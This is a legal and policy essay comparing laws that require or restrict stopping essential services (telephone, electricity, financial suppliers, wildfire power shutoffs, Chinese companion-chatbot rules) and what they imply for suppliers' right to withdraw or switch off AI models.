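A military has good reason not to depend on software that a supplier can turn off. Soldiers cannot pause a battle to negotiate with the supplier, and damages paid a year later do not help a unit that lost its targeting software under fire. Even if the supplier means well, a hacker or a foreign government could get hold of the same switch. The supplier may also be wrong about the facts, because it cannot see classified operations. And in a democracy, decisions about the use of force belong to officials who answer to voters.

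One argument for letting the supplier intervene is that it sees how the model behaves for millions of other users, so it may discover a serious fault long before any one customer does. If the supplier has no access to the military's copy, that copy will keep making the same mistake until someone in the military acts on a warning. Testing before installation reduces the risk but will not find every fault. In the California case, the government itself stressed how hard it is to detect flaws in an AI model.

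Both concerns arise in a hypothetical case. A navy uses a model to sort 10,000 sensor alerts a day, and the developer learns from a civilian customer that the model silently drops 0.5% of them, or 50 a day. If the developer could switch the model off remotely, it might do so during an attack, leaving the crew to sort every alert by hand. If it couldn't, it would have to persuade the navy that the fault is real. A sound decision requires both the developer's knowledge of the fault and the crew's knowledge of the attack.

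This favours giving the switch to the military, provided that the supplier must report serious faults at once and a named officer has the authority to act on the report and a fallback to use. Claude Gov already met the military's main demand, since only the department and its contractors could stop it. The supplier's concern is harder to satisfy, because Anthropic could not see the department's prompts and would not learn of a fault that appeared only in military use unless the department chose to tell it.

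## Laws that forbid stopping an essential service

Older laws protect whole communities that depend on a telephone line or a power station, whereas the Pentagon wanted a guarantee of supply for one customer. These laws show how a duty to keep a service running affects an operator that wants to stop. Legislators did not write them for AI, and no country is known to have placed a general duty on AI developers to keep a model running. A developer can still come under a narrower duty through its customers, most clearly in European finance.

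### Permission to end a telephone service

Under Section 214 of the Communications Act, as published by GovInfo, an American telephone company cannot stop serving a town until the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) certifies that "neither the present nor future public convenience and necessity will be adversely affected". The FCC has traditionally considered what it costs the carrier to continue, how much the public needs the service and those particular facilities, and whether customers have adequate alternatives at a reasonable price. It normally grants the certificate unless customers would have no reasonable substitute.

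The carrier must notify its customers, state officials and the Secretary of Defense (FindLaw, 2025). Customers can object, but permission is automatic on the 31st day after the FCC announces the application unless the FCC holds it back for closer study. Carriers with market power used to wait 60 days, but the FCC's *Reducing Barriers to Network Improvements and Service Changes* (2026) applied the 31-day period to all applications. If a carrier stops without permission, the government, an affected state or any other interested party can ask a court for an injunction.

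A month's wait is reasonable for a company retiring a copper network but far too long for an operator whose system has become dangerous. The statute lets the FCC authorise a temporary or emergency stoppage without the full procedure. The FCC's rules apply this exception to interruptions caused by conditions beyond the carrier's control, such as a storm or the theft of copper cable, and let the carrier apply afterwards. The exception less clearly covers a carrier that chooses to stop because it has found a fault in its own system.

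Section 214 protects the service rather than the equipment. TLP's *FCC Releases Adopted R&O Modernizing Networks and Services* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that carriers no longer have to file notices of network changes with the FCC, but still need its approval if retiring copper lines would end a service. Having to keep a service running can be expensive. In *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2026), the FCC's chairman wrote that one provider reported spending about $6bn a year on copper lines for a dwindling number of customers, though that provider stood to gain from looser rules.

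The section applies to telecommunications carriers, and AI developers are not carriers. The Act separately defines an "information service", which includes a capability for "generating" information over telecommunications. A chatbot fits that definition much better. A telephone company that used AI to manage its network could switch the AI off without permission as long as its customers' service did not get worse.

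### The Michigan plant that could not close

Consumers Energy, a Michigan utility, planned to close its J.H. Campbell coal plant on 31 May 2025. It had worked on the plan for several years, according to the D.C. Circuit in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). The state's regulator and MISO, which coordinates the grid across 15 states, had both approved it. On 23 May the US Department of Energy ordered MISO and the company to keep the plant available for another 90 days.

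The department relied on section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets it order a plant to generate electricity in an emergency. It can act without notice or a hearing and renew an order every 90 days, according to the National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE*. Between 1977 and 2024 it issued 21 such orders, for short crises such as hurricanes and extreme heat. It has issued 61 in the last two years, some to keep seven plants open past their retirement dates.

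Under Section 202(c), an owner therefore has no duty to generate power until an order arrives, and can close a plant before then, subject to state and grid rules. An order can arrive after the owner has arranged the plant's replacement. In December 2025, the Department of Energy ordered the owners of a unit at Craig Station in Colorado to keep it available after it had already broken down. The owners said they would have to repair it to comply.

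The orders had cost Consumers Energy $259m by 30 June 2026, net of the $239m the plant earned in the electricity market, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE Orders Campbell Coal Plant Kept Available Into 2027* (2026). UA.News' *US DOE issues seventh order keeping Michigan coal plant open* reported that the company expects to claim $303m for the period to 30 September. That is roughly $610,000 a day since the first order.

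Consumers Energy does not expect to bear this cost. It can seek reimbursement through the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity prices. In August 2025 FERC agreed to spread the cost over customers in MISO's northern and central regions, so households there would pay through their bills. When the case reached court in May 2026, the company's lawyer asked the judges not to undermine this reimbursement, Inside Climate News reported. He put the net cost at $43m, far below the figure the company filed two months later.

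The company obeyed every order, while Michigan, two other states and environmental groups fought the department in court. The company had little legal reason to resist, because it could hope to recover its costs and section 202(c) protects a company from liability for actions it takes to comply, even if a court later sets the order aside. Like section 707 of the Defense Production Act, section 202(c) gives no matching protection to an operator that stops its service.

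On 11 September 2026 three judges unanimously set aside the first Campbell order, ruling that a general forecast of tight supplies was not enough to justify it. CBS News' *Federal court rejects Trump order keeping west Michigan coal plant open* quotes Judge Cornelia Pillard calling the power "a narrow, last-resort backstop". FOX 2's *Court strikes down Trump order keeping Michigan coal plant open* reports that the judges accepted the department might have been right to intervene if it had "pinpointed a concrete supply issue" likely to cause a blackout.

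The plant kept running despite the ruling. The ruling concerned an order that had expired a year earlier, and Consumers Energy said it would comply with the current one until mid-November, as reported in Common Dreams' *Federal Appellate Court Kills Trump Bid to Keep 'Old, Expensive, and Dirty'*. On 13 November the department issued a seventh order, which lasts until 12 February 2027. The department had also asked the full court to rehear the case, according to CBS News' *Defying court order, Energy Department forces Michigan coal plant to stay open*, and the D.C. Circuit normally delays a ruling's formal effect until it has dealt with such a request. Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority To Prevent Coal Plant* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes cost recovery under these orders as unresolved.

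The department says its orders have prevented blackouts and probably saved lives. Environmental groups reply that there is no evidence Campbell was ever needed to avoid a grid emergency. The department's concern is serious because a winter blackout can kill, but the case shows how long a doubtful order can last. The first Campbell order ran for 90 days, and the court ruled more than 15 months after the department issued that order. If Congress gave officials a similar power over AI, a developer might have to run a model it distrusted for longer than most models stay current.

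### Transition periods for banks' suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, uses contracts to keep services running. It covers banks, insurers and most other regulated financial firms. Article 28 requires these firms to have a tested plan for leaving any technology supplier that supports a critical or important function. Article 30 requires the contract with that supplier to include a "mandatory adequate transition period", during which the supplier continues the service while the firm moves to another supplier or takes the work in-house.

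DORA does not specify the length of this period. A bank that could change models in two weeks might accept 30 days, while one that would have to revalidate a credit-scoring system might want a year. A developer that ordinarily retires models on a few months' notice could breach a contract that requires a year.

These terms apply to an AI developer when it sells a continuing digital service to a covered firm, such as a bank, and the firm uses the service for a function whose failure would seriously damage the firm's finances, services or compliance with its licence. A model that screens payments for fraud would probably qualify, but one that drafts job advertisements would not. The bank decides whether the service qualifies, so the developer may first learn of the decision when it receives the draft contract. If the bank downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, there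 is no continuing supplier of the model for the terms to bind.

Many banks instead get a model through a cloud host or a software company, which then owes the bank the transition period as the direct supplier. EU rules on subcontracting, adopted in 2025, require the direct supplier to keep a critical service going even if a subcontractor fails, so a careful supplier will ask the developer for a matching promise. A developer could then be obliged to keep its model running for a software company without having dealt with any bank.

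European supervisors also name suppliers that are critical to the financial system and oversee them directly. Their first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no specialist AI developer. If a listed supplier's service is dangerous, DORA lets national authorities, as a last resort, order the supplier's financial customers to suspend their use of it.

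Neither Article 28 nor Article 30 makes an exception for a supplier that discovers a danger. However, the transition period is part of the rules on ending a contract, and a supplier that suspends a model for three days to repair it has not ended the contract. A bank and a developer could agree on both a six-month transition and a right to suspend the model in an emergency, provided the bank had some way to manage during the suspension.

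These terms are harder to apply to a model that the developer cannot repair. The developer could offer a safer substitute, but whether that satisfies the contract depends on how the contract describes the service. A developer that promised fraud screening to a stated accuracy can change the model behind it, but one that promised a named version of a model may have to choose between breaking the contract and leaving the fault in place.

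### Market makers with a duty to quote and a kill function

A market maker is a firm that continually offers to buy and sell a security, so that other investors can trade when they want. Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, a firm that does this by algorithm must sign an agreement with the exchange and keep quoting prices for a minimum part of the day, which detailed rules set at half of the trading hours. On an exchange with eight and a half hours of continuous trading, the firm can therefore be absent for up to four and a quarter hours a day without giving a reason.

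The rules also excuse a firm from quoting in listed exceptional circumstances. Some affect the whole market, such as extreme volatility, war or cyber sabotage, and the exchange announces them. Others affect one firm, including a technical fault that prevents it from managing its risks prudently. A firm with such a fault can stop quoting without waiting for the exchange.

The same firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, which the rules call "kill functionality". Its compliance staff must either have access to this function or be in contact at all times with someone who does. A failure at Knight Capital, a large American market maker, shows why speed matters. On 1 August 2012 its faulty software sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market, and the firm lost more than $460m in about 45 minutes.

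The duty to quote rarely conflicts with the duty to have a kill function, because the list of excuses covers most situations in which a firm would use the function. For example, a firm that cancels its orders because its algorithm has malfunctioned is then excused from quoting. But these excuses may let many firms withdraw at once in a crisis, when investors most need someone to trade with, so exchanges must offer extra incentives for quoting when markets are under stress.

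These rules already cover AI that sets the terms of orders with little or no human involvement. The duties fall on the trading firm, and a developer that supplied the model would owe the firm only what their contract required. If the developer withdrew the model, the firm could probably claim the excuse for a failure of an essential system, at least until it had time to install another model.

### Permission, notice, safety and compensation

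| Regime | Permission to stop | Notice | Safety exception | Who pays for continued service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 214 | The FCC's certificate, often automatic after 31 days | To customers and officials | Emergency stoppages beyond the carrier's control | The carrier, from its ordinary revenue |
| Section 202(c) | None under this section until an order arrives; then the owner must wait for it to end | The department can act without any | None written for unsafe equipment | The owner at first, then electricity customers if FERC agrees |
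| DORA | None from a regulator, but the contract must provide a transition | As the contract provides | None, though the contract may allow suspension | The customer, at the contract price |
| EU market making | None for each stoppage | The exchange announces market-wide events | Yes, including the firm's own technical faults | The firm, with incentives from the exchange |

The market-making rules suit a dangerous AI system best because the operator can stop first and justify the decision afterwards. Section 214 also allows this, but only for causes outside the carrier's control, and an AI developer's most likely reason to stop is a fault in its own model. The American electricity rules that let utilities cut power to prevent wildfires are a closer parallel.

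Copying the market-making rules would not be enough for every use of AI. When one market maker stops, others usually keep quoting, so investors lose little, but a hospital that has rebuilt its emergency department around one model may have nobody to take over if that model is switched off. In such cases, an operator's right to stop at once is easier to defend if the law also requires a fallback, as some AI bills would.

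Compensation makes a continuity duty fairer, but it can also make a provider less likely to challenge the duty. Consumers Energy had no financial reason to fight orders that its customers would pay for. A developer guaranteed payment for running a doubtful model might be equally passive, and the public would then depend on lawsuits by outsiders, who would know much less about the model.

### Regulating AI as a utility

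Some scholars want to apply utility law to the AI industry itself. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman divide AI into layers, including chips, cloud computing, models and applications. A few companies dominate several of these layers, partly because entry costs so much. Narechania and Sitaraman propose remedies that American law has long used on railways and telephone networks, such as separating businesses in different layers and requiring a dominant supplier to treat customers equally. They also favour public alternatives to private suppliers.

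These remedies address market power, and most of them would not forbid a shutdown. A duty of equal treatment governs whom a company serves and on what terms while it is in business. Utility law has often added a second duty not to abandon the service without permission, as section 214 does. A legislature could adopt the first duty without the second, and Narechania and Sitaraman's argument for open access does not depend on the second.

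A duty to treat customers equally could still distort decisions about safety. A developer that cuts off one customer it suspects of misuse can face a complaint of discrimination, which it would avoid by withdrawing the model from everyone. Utility law generally allows reasonable distinctions between customers, so a documented safety reason should be a good defence. But a developer worried about such a complaint might leave the customer connected, or withdraw the model from everyone when a narrower step would have been enough.

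The best argument for a duty not to abandon a service is that its users may depend on it. If most hospitals or tax offices in a country relied on one developer, a sudden withdrawal could do as much damage as a long power cut, and a rule requiring permission to withdraw would at least force the developer to plan a handover. Such dependence is not yet usual. Customers who lost Fable 5 could use Anthropic's other models or those of its rivals. Under a test like the FCC's, which gives weight to alternatives, a regulator would probably approve most withdrawals, so the rule would mainly add delay.

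Utilities also usually get something in return for their duty, such as a protected territory or prices that cover their costs. AI developers have neither. In *Brooks-Scanlon v Railroad Commission* (1920), the US Supreme Court held that Louisiana could not force a company to keep running a railway at a loss. A developer might use that case to resist a duty to keep an unprofitable model in service without compensation, although a legislature could respond by letting the developer raise its prices.

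American airline law is a useful precedent for legislators who want to keep an essential service running without forcing a developer to keep a dangerous model in use. An airline that wants to end the last essential service to certain small towns must give 140 days' notice. The government can then require it to keep flying, with compensation, until a replacement arrives. These rules don't require the airline to fly an unsafe aircraft. A similar AI law would require a developer to maintain a function, or help customers move to another supplier, but would let it stop any particular model immediately. The law would work less well if the same fault affected every model the developer could offer as a substitute.

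## Power shutoffs for wildfire safety

In high winds, a live power line can break or touch a tree and start a fire. An electricity company can prevent these fires by cutting the power before the wind arrives, which regulators in the western United States call a public safety power shutoff. Customers have sued one company for cutting the power and another for leaving it on. Unlike the owner of the Michigan coal plant, which was ordered to keep it running, these companies usually decide for themselves whether to cut the power.

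### The choice before a windstorm

A fallen power line cannot ignite dry grass if it carries no current. The power company watches the forecast for strong wind, low humidity and dry vegetation, chooses which lines to shut off and warns the customers on those lines. After the wind drops, crews inspect the lines for damage before turning the power back on, so an outage lasts longer than the wind.

Shutoffs can seriously harm customers. Home ventilators and oxygen machines stop when their batteries run down. Households with electric well pumps lose their water, which they may need to fight a fire. In late October 2019, more than half the mobile-phone sites in Marin County, north of San Francisco, stopped working, which left some residents with no easy way to receive a warning or call for help.

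Leaving the power on also carries a large financial risk. California law can make a private utility pay for property that its equipment burns, even if the company was careful. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which serves most of northern California, filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 facing potential claims of about $30bn from the fires of 2017 and 2018. A customer whose food spoils during a shutoff has a much smaller claim, but a single shutoff can affect hundreds of thousands of customers.

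### How California came to allow shutoffs

In 2009, San Diego Gas & Electric, whose lines had started large fires in 2007, proposed a shutoff programme. The state's regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), at first rejected it. The CPUC accepted that existing law let a utility cut the power in an emergency, but told the company that any new proposal had to weigh the reduction in fire risk against the harm to customers. This is the clearest Californian example of an operator that wanted to cut the power and met a legal obstacle.

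The CPUC gave San Diego Gas & Electric guidelines for shutoffs in 2012 and extended them to the state's other investor-owned electricity companies in July 2018, after a record fire season. It adopted fuller rules in May 2019. Under these, a company must:

- reasonably believe that there is an "imminent and significant" risk of fire, and treat a shutoff as a last resort;
- identify the dangers of cutting the power and conclude that the benefit is greater;
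- warn customers as soon as practicable and plan how to reduce the harm to them;
- report to the CPUC afterwards, so that it can review whether the shutoff was reasonable.

The CPUC declined to make any particular wind speed decisive. It reasoned that only the company knows its equipment in enough detail to make the decision. The company can therefore shut off power first and justify the decision later, much as a market maker with a technical fault can under European rules.

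### *Gantner v PG&E*

Anthony Gantner, a PG&E customer, brought a class action over the company's autumn 2019 shutoffs. He sought $2.5bn for Californians who had gone without power for days, to cover harms such as spoiled food, lost business and homes without running water. He argued that decades of negligent maintenance had left the lines so dangerous that PG&E had to turn them off. He did not allege that the shutoffs were unnecessary or that PG&E had broken the CPUC's rules.

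One California statute lets customers sue a utility for unlawful acts, but another, section 1759 of the Public Utilities Code, prevents most courts from interfering with the work of the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). A bankruptcy court and a federal district court relied on section 1759 to dismiss the claim. The federal appeals court then asked the California Supreme Court to interpret that section.

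Justice Liu (2023), in *Gantner v. PG&E Corp*, wrote for a unanimous court that section 1759 barred the suit. The section bars a claim if the CPUC has authority over the subject, it has used that authority, and the claim would obstruct its policy. Both sides agreed that the CPUC regulated shutoffs, so the case depended on whether awarding damages would obstruct that regulation.

Liu gave two main reasons why it would. The CPUC wants a company to decide on a shutoff by comparing the dangers to the public, and a claim for billions of dollars would make the company more likely to consider its own exposure to lawsuits as well. A trial would also duplicate the CPUC's review on a different basis. The CPUC examines the weather and the state of the grid at the time of the decision, whereas Gantner wanted a jury to examine maintenance going back decades.

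Gantner objected that this gave PG&E a "free pass" for negligence. The court answered that customers can complain to the CPUC and take part in its rulemaking, but it accepted that the CPUC cannot award them damages. The court left the problem of uncompensated customers to the legislature.

The objection has some force, because a company that neglects its lines and then turns them off in every storm makes its customers bear some of the losses from its neglect. But if the company had to pay for each justified shutoff, it would have a reason to leave dangerous lines on during a storm, when it is too late to repair them. Even without such payments, liability for fires gives the company a reason to maintain its lines.

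The ruling does not grant general immunity. The court left open whether customers could sue over a shutoff that was negligent and broke the CPUC's rules, and whether they could bring a more limited claim over maintenance. It also did not decide the effect of a clause in PG&E's terms of service that the company says excludes liability whenever PG&E, in its sole judgment, considers a shutoff necessary for public safety.

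### Penalties for badly run shutoffs

The CPUC penalised PG&E $106m for how it carried out the 2019 shutoffs. The company's website failed, its online outage maps were inaccurate, and it gave no advance notice to about 50,000 customers, about 1,100 of whom were on a programme for people with medical needs. The CPUC (2021) subtracted $86m for bill credits that PG&E had already given customers at the governor's request. Shareholders paid the remaining $20m, less than 1% of what Gantner had claimed.

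In a separate decision, the CPUC found that PG&E had not properly identified the dangers of cutting the power or weighed them against the benefits. Liu quotes the regulator as "reluctant to impose monetary penalties" because it also wanted utilities to be willing to use shutoffs. Utilities can normally raise their rates later to recover revenue they lose when sales fall. The CPUC instead barred them from doing this for future shutoffs until they had improved their assessment of the risks.

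PG&E thus paid most for failing to warn people and comparatively little for poorly analyzing whether to shut off the power. This matters because better notice avoids the first kind of penalty, while a company can always avoid a penalty for a wrongful shutoff by leaving the power on.

The finding also fits the earlier expected-cost example, in which an operator that pays for a disaster but not for its customers' losses may stop too readily. PG&E had just gone bankrupt over fires when it cut the power without properly considering who would suffer. That does not prove that it cut the power too often, and Gantner did not claim that it had.

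### The Oregon fires of September 2020

The utility PacifiCorp faced the opposite complaint. Over the Labor Day weekend of 2020, a windstorm struck Oregon, and fires across the state destroyed more than 3,000 buildings and killed 11 people, according to KLCC's *Wildfire survivors pack courtroom for PacifiCorp lawsuit* (2026). Residents blamed four of the fires on PacifiCorp's power lines and brought a class action, *James v PacifiCorp*.

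Doug Grafe, then Oregon's chief of fire protection, testified that he tried to persuade the utilities to cut power in a roughly 15-minute call at 8 p.m. on Labor Day. He had no authority to order a shutoff. Urness, a reporter for the *Salem Statesman Journal*, wrote that Portland General Electric and Consumers Power cut power to some areas that night and that PacifiCorp did not. The other companies' decisions weaken any argument that a shutoff was impractical for PacifiCorp, although each company had different lines and customers.

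PacifiCorp told the jury that the shutoffs its critics wanted would have cut power to hospitals and hampered emergency services, according to LexisNexis' *James et al. v. PacifiCorp et al*. In a related trial in 2024, the company claimed it had turned off certain lines but had not wanted to risk a wider shutdown, according to LexisNexis' *In Re: PacifiCorp*. The concern was reasonable because, although hospitals usually have backup generators, small clinics, water systems and people with medical equipment at home may not. It is a stronger argument against cutting power to a whole region than against turning off a few lines through a forest.

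The company seems to have been badly prepared to make that distinction. The chief executive of its Pacific Power division could not name any company policy that staff had used to deal with the storm (Salvatore, 2023, *PacifiCorp Exec Can't Name Wildfire Responses In Testimony*). The plaintiffs also alleged that PacifiCorp had not collected weather data detailed enough to consider shutoffs outside a few areas it had marked in advance. An executive who helped direct its emergency centre rejected the claim that the company had failed to cut the power (Salvatore, 2023, *Blaze Intel Didn't Demand Shutoffs, PacifiCorp Jury Told*).

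The plaintiffs challenged PacifiCorp's decision to leave its lines on before the storm, and also alleged that it left lines on after it knew that some had fallen and after its equipment had started fires. Even if an operator reasonably keeps a system running based on a forecast, continuing to run it may become unreasonable once reports of damage come in.

### The verdict and the appeal

In June 2023 the jury found PacifiCorp grossly negligent and awarded the 17 named plaintiffs about $89m, including $17m in punitive damages. It also held the company liable to a wider class, which The Christian Science Monitor's *Should a power company pay for wildfire damage* describes as the owners of nearly 2,500 properties. Later juries set damages for small groups of class members. *PacifiCorp now owes over $1B in Oregon wildfires class-action lawsuit* (Ehrlich, 2026) reports that one jury awarded $305m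 to 16 people in February 2026, which took the total past $1bn.

Two months later, in *James v. PacifiCorp* (2026), the Oregon Court of Appeals reversed the original verdict. The trial judge had told jurors that they could "assume that the evidence at the trial applies to all class members". The appeals court held that the instruction was wrong because the fires had burned in different places and, according to the plaintiffs, harmed people in different ways.

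The causes were especially hard to separate in the Santiam Canyon, site of the largest of the four fires. A fire started by lightning was already burning nearby and later swept through the canyon. PacifiCorp admitted that its equipment had started one fire there but blamed embers from the lightning fire for many others. The plaintiffs replied that PacifiCorp was responsible even for houses the lightning fire had destroyed, because fires from its lines had forced the firefighters to leave.

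The ruling removed $1.25bn of awards to 201 people, an average of about $6m each, but did not establish that leaving the power on was reasonable. At a hearing on 3 November, many justices of the Oregon Supreme Court doubted that the instruction had confused the jury, KLCC reported. On 20 November the court widened its review to every error PacifiCorp had alleged, which may include whether the four fires belonged in one case. Claims Journal's *Berkshire-Owned Utility Lauds Oregon High Court's Expanded Review of Wildfire Suit* (2026) reports that the parties will file their arguments in early 2027, with no further damages trials in the meantime. If the plaintiffs ultimately win, PacifiCorp could owe tens of billions of dollars.

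### Whether fear of lawsuits delayed shutoffs

No testimony or internal document in the public record of these cases shows that a utility left the power on because customers might sue over the outage. PacifiCorp said it kept the power on because an outage would harm hospitals and emergency services. A company that feared lawsuits might well give the same reason, but nothing reported from the trial contradicts PacifiCorp's account. The record may also be incomplete, because the judge instructed the jury about evidence that PacifiCorp had allegedly destroyed after the Santiam Canyon fires.

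Hawaiian Electric had no programme of preventive shutoffs when a fire in Lahaina killed 102 people in August 2023. The reason it gave that month was also the harm an outage would do, rather than the legal claims that might follow. Its chief executive pointed out that the town's water pumps needed electricity and that firefighters needed the water.

In California, PG&E considered a power shutoff in November 2018 but called it off because the weather did not meet its criteria. The Camp Fire, which killed 85 people, started the same week at one of its high-voltage lines. PG&E's shutoff programme did not then cover lines of that voltage, so that line would have stayed on even if the shutoff had gone ahead. Protection from lawsuits would not have fixed this flaw in the plan.

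*Gantner* does not establish that liability has deterred shutoffs. Liu's point about liability was a prediction about future decisions, and the court did not find that a lawsuit had influenced a past one. Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric (2022) filed a brief asking the court to bar Gantner's suit, which shows that utilities wanted the protection, but not that they had avoided shutoffs without it.

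There is better evidence that liability for fires encourages shutoffs. PG&E used them far more after its fire losses, and Hawaiian Electric started a shutoff programme in July 2024, a month before it agreed to pay about $2bn towards a $4bn settlement over the Lahaina fire. But the deaths and pressure from officials would also have pushed the companies towards shutoffs.

### How the use of shutoffs changed

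PG&E made its first preventive shutoff in October 2018, three months after the CPUC extended its guidelines to the company. The approximate figures below count an account once for each time it lost power.

| Year | PG&E accounts cut off | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 60,000 | The CPUC's guidelines reach PG&E in July; the Camp Fire follows in November |
| 2019 | 2 million | PG&E goes bankrupt; the CPUC adopts fuller rules |
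| 2020 | 650,000 | PG&E divides its network into smaller sections |
| 2021 | 80,000 | The CPUC penalises the 2019 shutoffs |
| 2022 | None | Autumn weather is milder |
| 2023 | 5,000 | The California Supreme Court decides *Gantner* in November |

The rise came soon after the rules, which suggests that the regulator's approval helped. But PG&E was also facing ruin from fire claims, and it is not possible to separate the two effects using these figures. Protection from customers' lawsuits was not necessary for the increase, since *Gantner* came four years after the peak. PG&E could already rely on its terms of service, but no court had settled what they covered.

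PG&E installed more weather stations and switches to let it cut power to a valley instead of a county, so the later fall in shutoffs does not mean that it became afraid to act. From 2021 it also set many lines to shut off within a tenth of a second when something touches them. These fast settings cause unplanned outages, and the affected customers get no warning.

Narrower shutoffs also have risks. In October 2019, PG&E turned off the smaller lines in part of Sonoma County but left a high-voltage line running, and a broken cable on that line started the Kincade Fire.

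Oregon also changed course. In 2021 its legislature required utilities to adopt wildfire plans with procedures for shutoffs, and PacifiCorp cut power to about 12,000 customers there during a windstorm in September 2022, nine months before the verdict in *James* but two years into the lawsuit.

### What carries over to AI

The most useful idea in *Gantner* is to separate the decision to stop from the earlier mistakes that made stopping necessary. A developer might train a model carelessly, discover a dangerous fault after release and withdraw it. If customers could recover their losses from the withdrawal by proving the careless training, the developer would save money by keeping quiet and leaving the model on. The law could instead penalise the careless training whether or not the developer withdraws the model, so that withdrawing it does not increase what the developer owes.

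California's approach to notice also suits AI shutdowns. A developer that withdraws a model at an hour's notice can still tell customers which services will fail and identify the customers who use the model in safety-critical work. It could fairly face a penalty for not doing so, even if nobody could sue it over the withdrawal.

However, an AI developer could not rely on *Gantner*. The court barred the suit because a regulator had approved shutoffs, set conditions for them and reviewed each one. Most AI developers have no regulator that oversees withdrawals this way. If a legislature copied only the bar on lawsuits, customers would get neither compensation nor an official review.

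A weather forecast also gives utilities a day or more to prepare, the danger ends when the wind drops, and crews can check a line by looking at it. An AI developer may learn of a fault from one ambiguous incident and not know when it will be safe to restart the system. Proving what caused the harm is also likely to be harder with AI. In Oregon, the parties are still arguing over what caused the fires after six years, even with burnt ground and fallen wires as evidence.

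Utilities and AI developers differ less in planning than it appears. Carrier Management (2021) reported an Associated Press investigation that found only a handful of PG&E's emergency staff had training in California's standard disaster playbook before the 2019 shutoffs. PG&E improved partly because it had to shut off power several times a year. A developer that seldom withdraws a widely used model doesn't get that practice, so it would have to rehearse, for instance by moving a few customers to a fallback for an hour.

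Lost business matters more to an AI developer than to a utility. Most of PG&E's customers could not change supplier during a shutoff, and before 2021 the company could recover much of the lost revenue through later rates. A developer can lose customers permanently, so protection from lawsuits would remove a smaller share of the total cost of shutting down its AI, even if the legislature copied California's system in full.

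## Retiring a companion chatbot in China and the United States

When a company retires a chatbot, it usually intends the change to be permanent. The loss can be painful for users of companion chatbots, which keep a consistent character and talk to the user as a friend or romantic partner. In July 2026, several of China's largest technology companies removed such characters from their AI apps as new rules took effect. In February of that year, on its second attempt, OpenAI had retired GPT-4o, a model some users had grown attached to.

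Companion chatbot users are consumers rather than businesses, and few of them lose much money when a service ends. Their legal protections are mostly notice and refunds, which make a planned retirement slower and more expensive.

### China's rules on ending a human-like service

Five government departments, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services in April 2026. They took effect on 15 July, as Chen reported in *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026). They cover services offered to the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of speaking to provide continuing emotional interaction. The measures exclude chatbots that only answer customers' questions or help with office work. The law firm Latham & Watkins' summary, *China Introduces Rules for AI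 Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), concludes that the measures probably do not apply to companies that offer the service from abroad.

Under Article 10, a provider must set safety requirements for every stage of a service, from launch to termination. The full text, translated by the Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所 in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), does not list what a termination plan must contain.

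Article 20 requires a provider to tell users before it ends a service. It sets no minimum notice period and does not require a refund or a regulator's permission. A provider that cannot tell users beforehand must promptly publish an announcement instead, so it can end a service without prior notice in an emergency.

Article 24 goes further by requiring a provider that discovers a major safety risk in its service to respond, for example by restricting functions or ending service to users, and to keep records of what it did. Perez found binding duties to stop an AI system in only seven of the forty laws, standards and policies he surveyed.

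The two articles do not make clear when a provider "cannot" give notice. Suppose an app has 10 million daily users, and a faulty update drives one user in a million into a serious crisis each day. If the company posted a notice and waited twelve days, about 120 users would suffer such a crisis in the meantime. Since Article 24 requires action against the danger, the sensible reading is that notice is impossible whenever waiting would leave users in danger. The measures do not spell this out, define a major risk or protect the provider from customers' claims. Still, a provider legally required to stop would have a good defense against most of those claims.

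In China, replacing a chatbot can take more paperwork than stopping it. When new technology changes a service significantly, the provider must assess its safety and report to the provincial regulator, which could delay a switch to a fallback. A provider that simply ends the service must cancel its registration under separate rules on algorithms within 20 working days after the shutdown.

The penalties are small. Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators can start with a warning and a deadline for correcting the problem. If the provider refuses to correct it or the case is serious, Article 30 says regulators must order the provider to stop the service and may fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). The maximum fine doubles if someone's life or health has been harmed. An order to stop the service would have little effect on a company that had already shut down its chatbot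 without telling anyone, but it matters more against a provider that keeps a dangerous service running.

### How Chinese companies ended their features

ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen let users design characters with their own personalities and voices. Both companies announced the end of these features in early July. The table uses the dates from ChinaTechNews.com's *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026).

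| Feature | Announced | Ended | Notice | Users' data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao's custom characters | 3 July | 15 July | 12 days | Available until 15 October |
| Qwen's human-like and user-made characters | 4 July | 10 July | 6 days | Settings and past conversations lost |
| Qwen's other agents | 4 July | 15 July | 11 days | Settings and past conversations lost |

Tencent had removed a similar feature from its Yuanbao assistant in June. The companies gave these notices before Article 20 was in force, so the dates reflect their own choices rather than the new duty. Qwen's human-like characters disappeared five days before Article 16 gave users a right to copy their chat records.

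Doubao called the change a "product adjustment", Ma and Zhang (2026) reported in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*. An analyst they interviewed thought the companies wanted to comply with the rules and to spend less on features with poor commercial prospects. The measures forbid virtual partners for minors and any service that fosters emotional dependence by pandering to users, but do not ban companions for adults. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to a separate companion app, according to Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companion features as China tightens rules*. Removing the feature from a general chatbot was probably easier than redesigning it.

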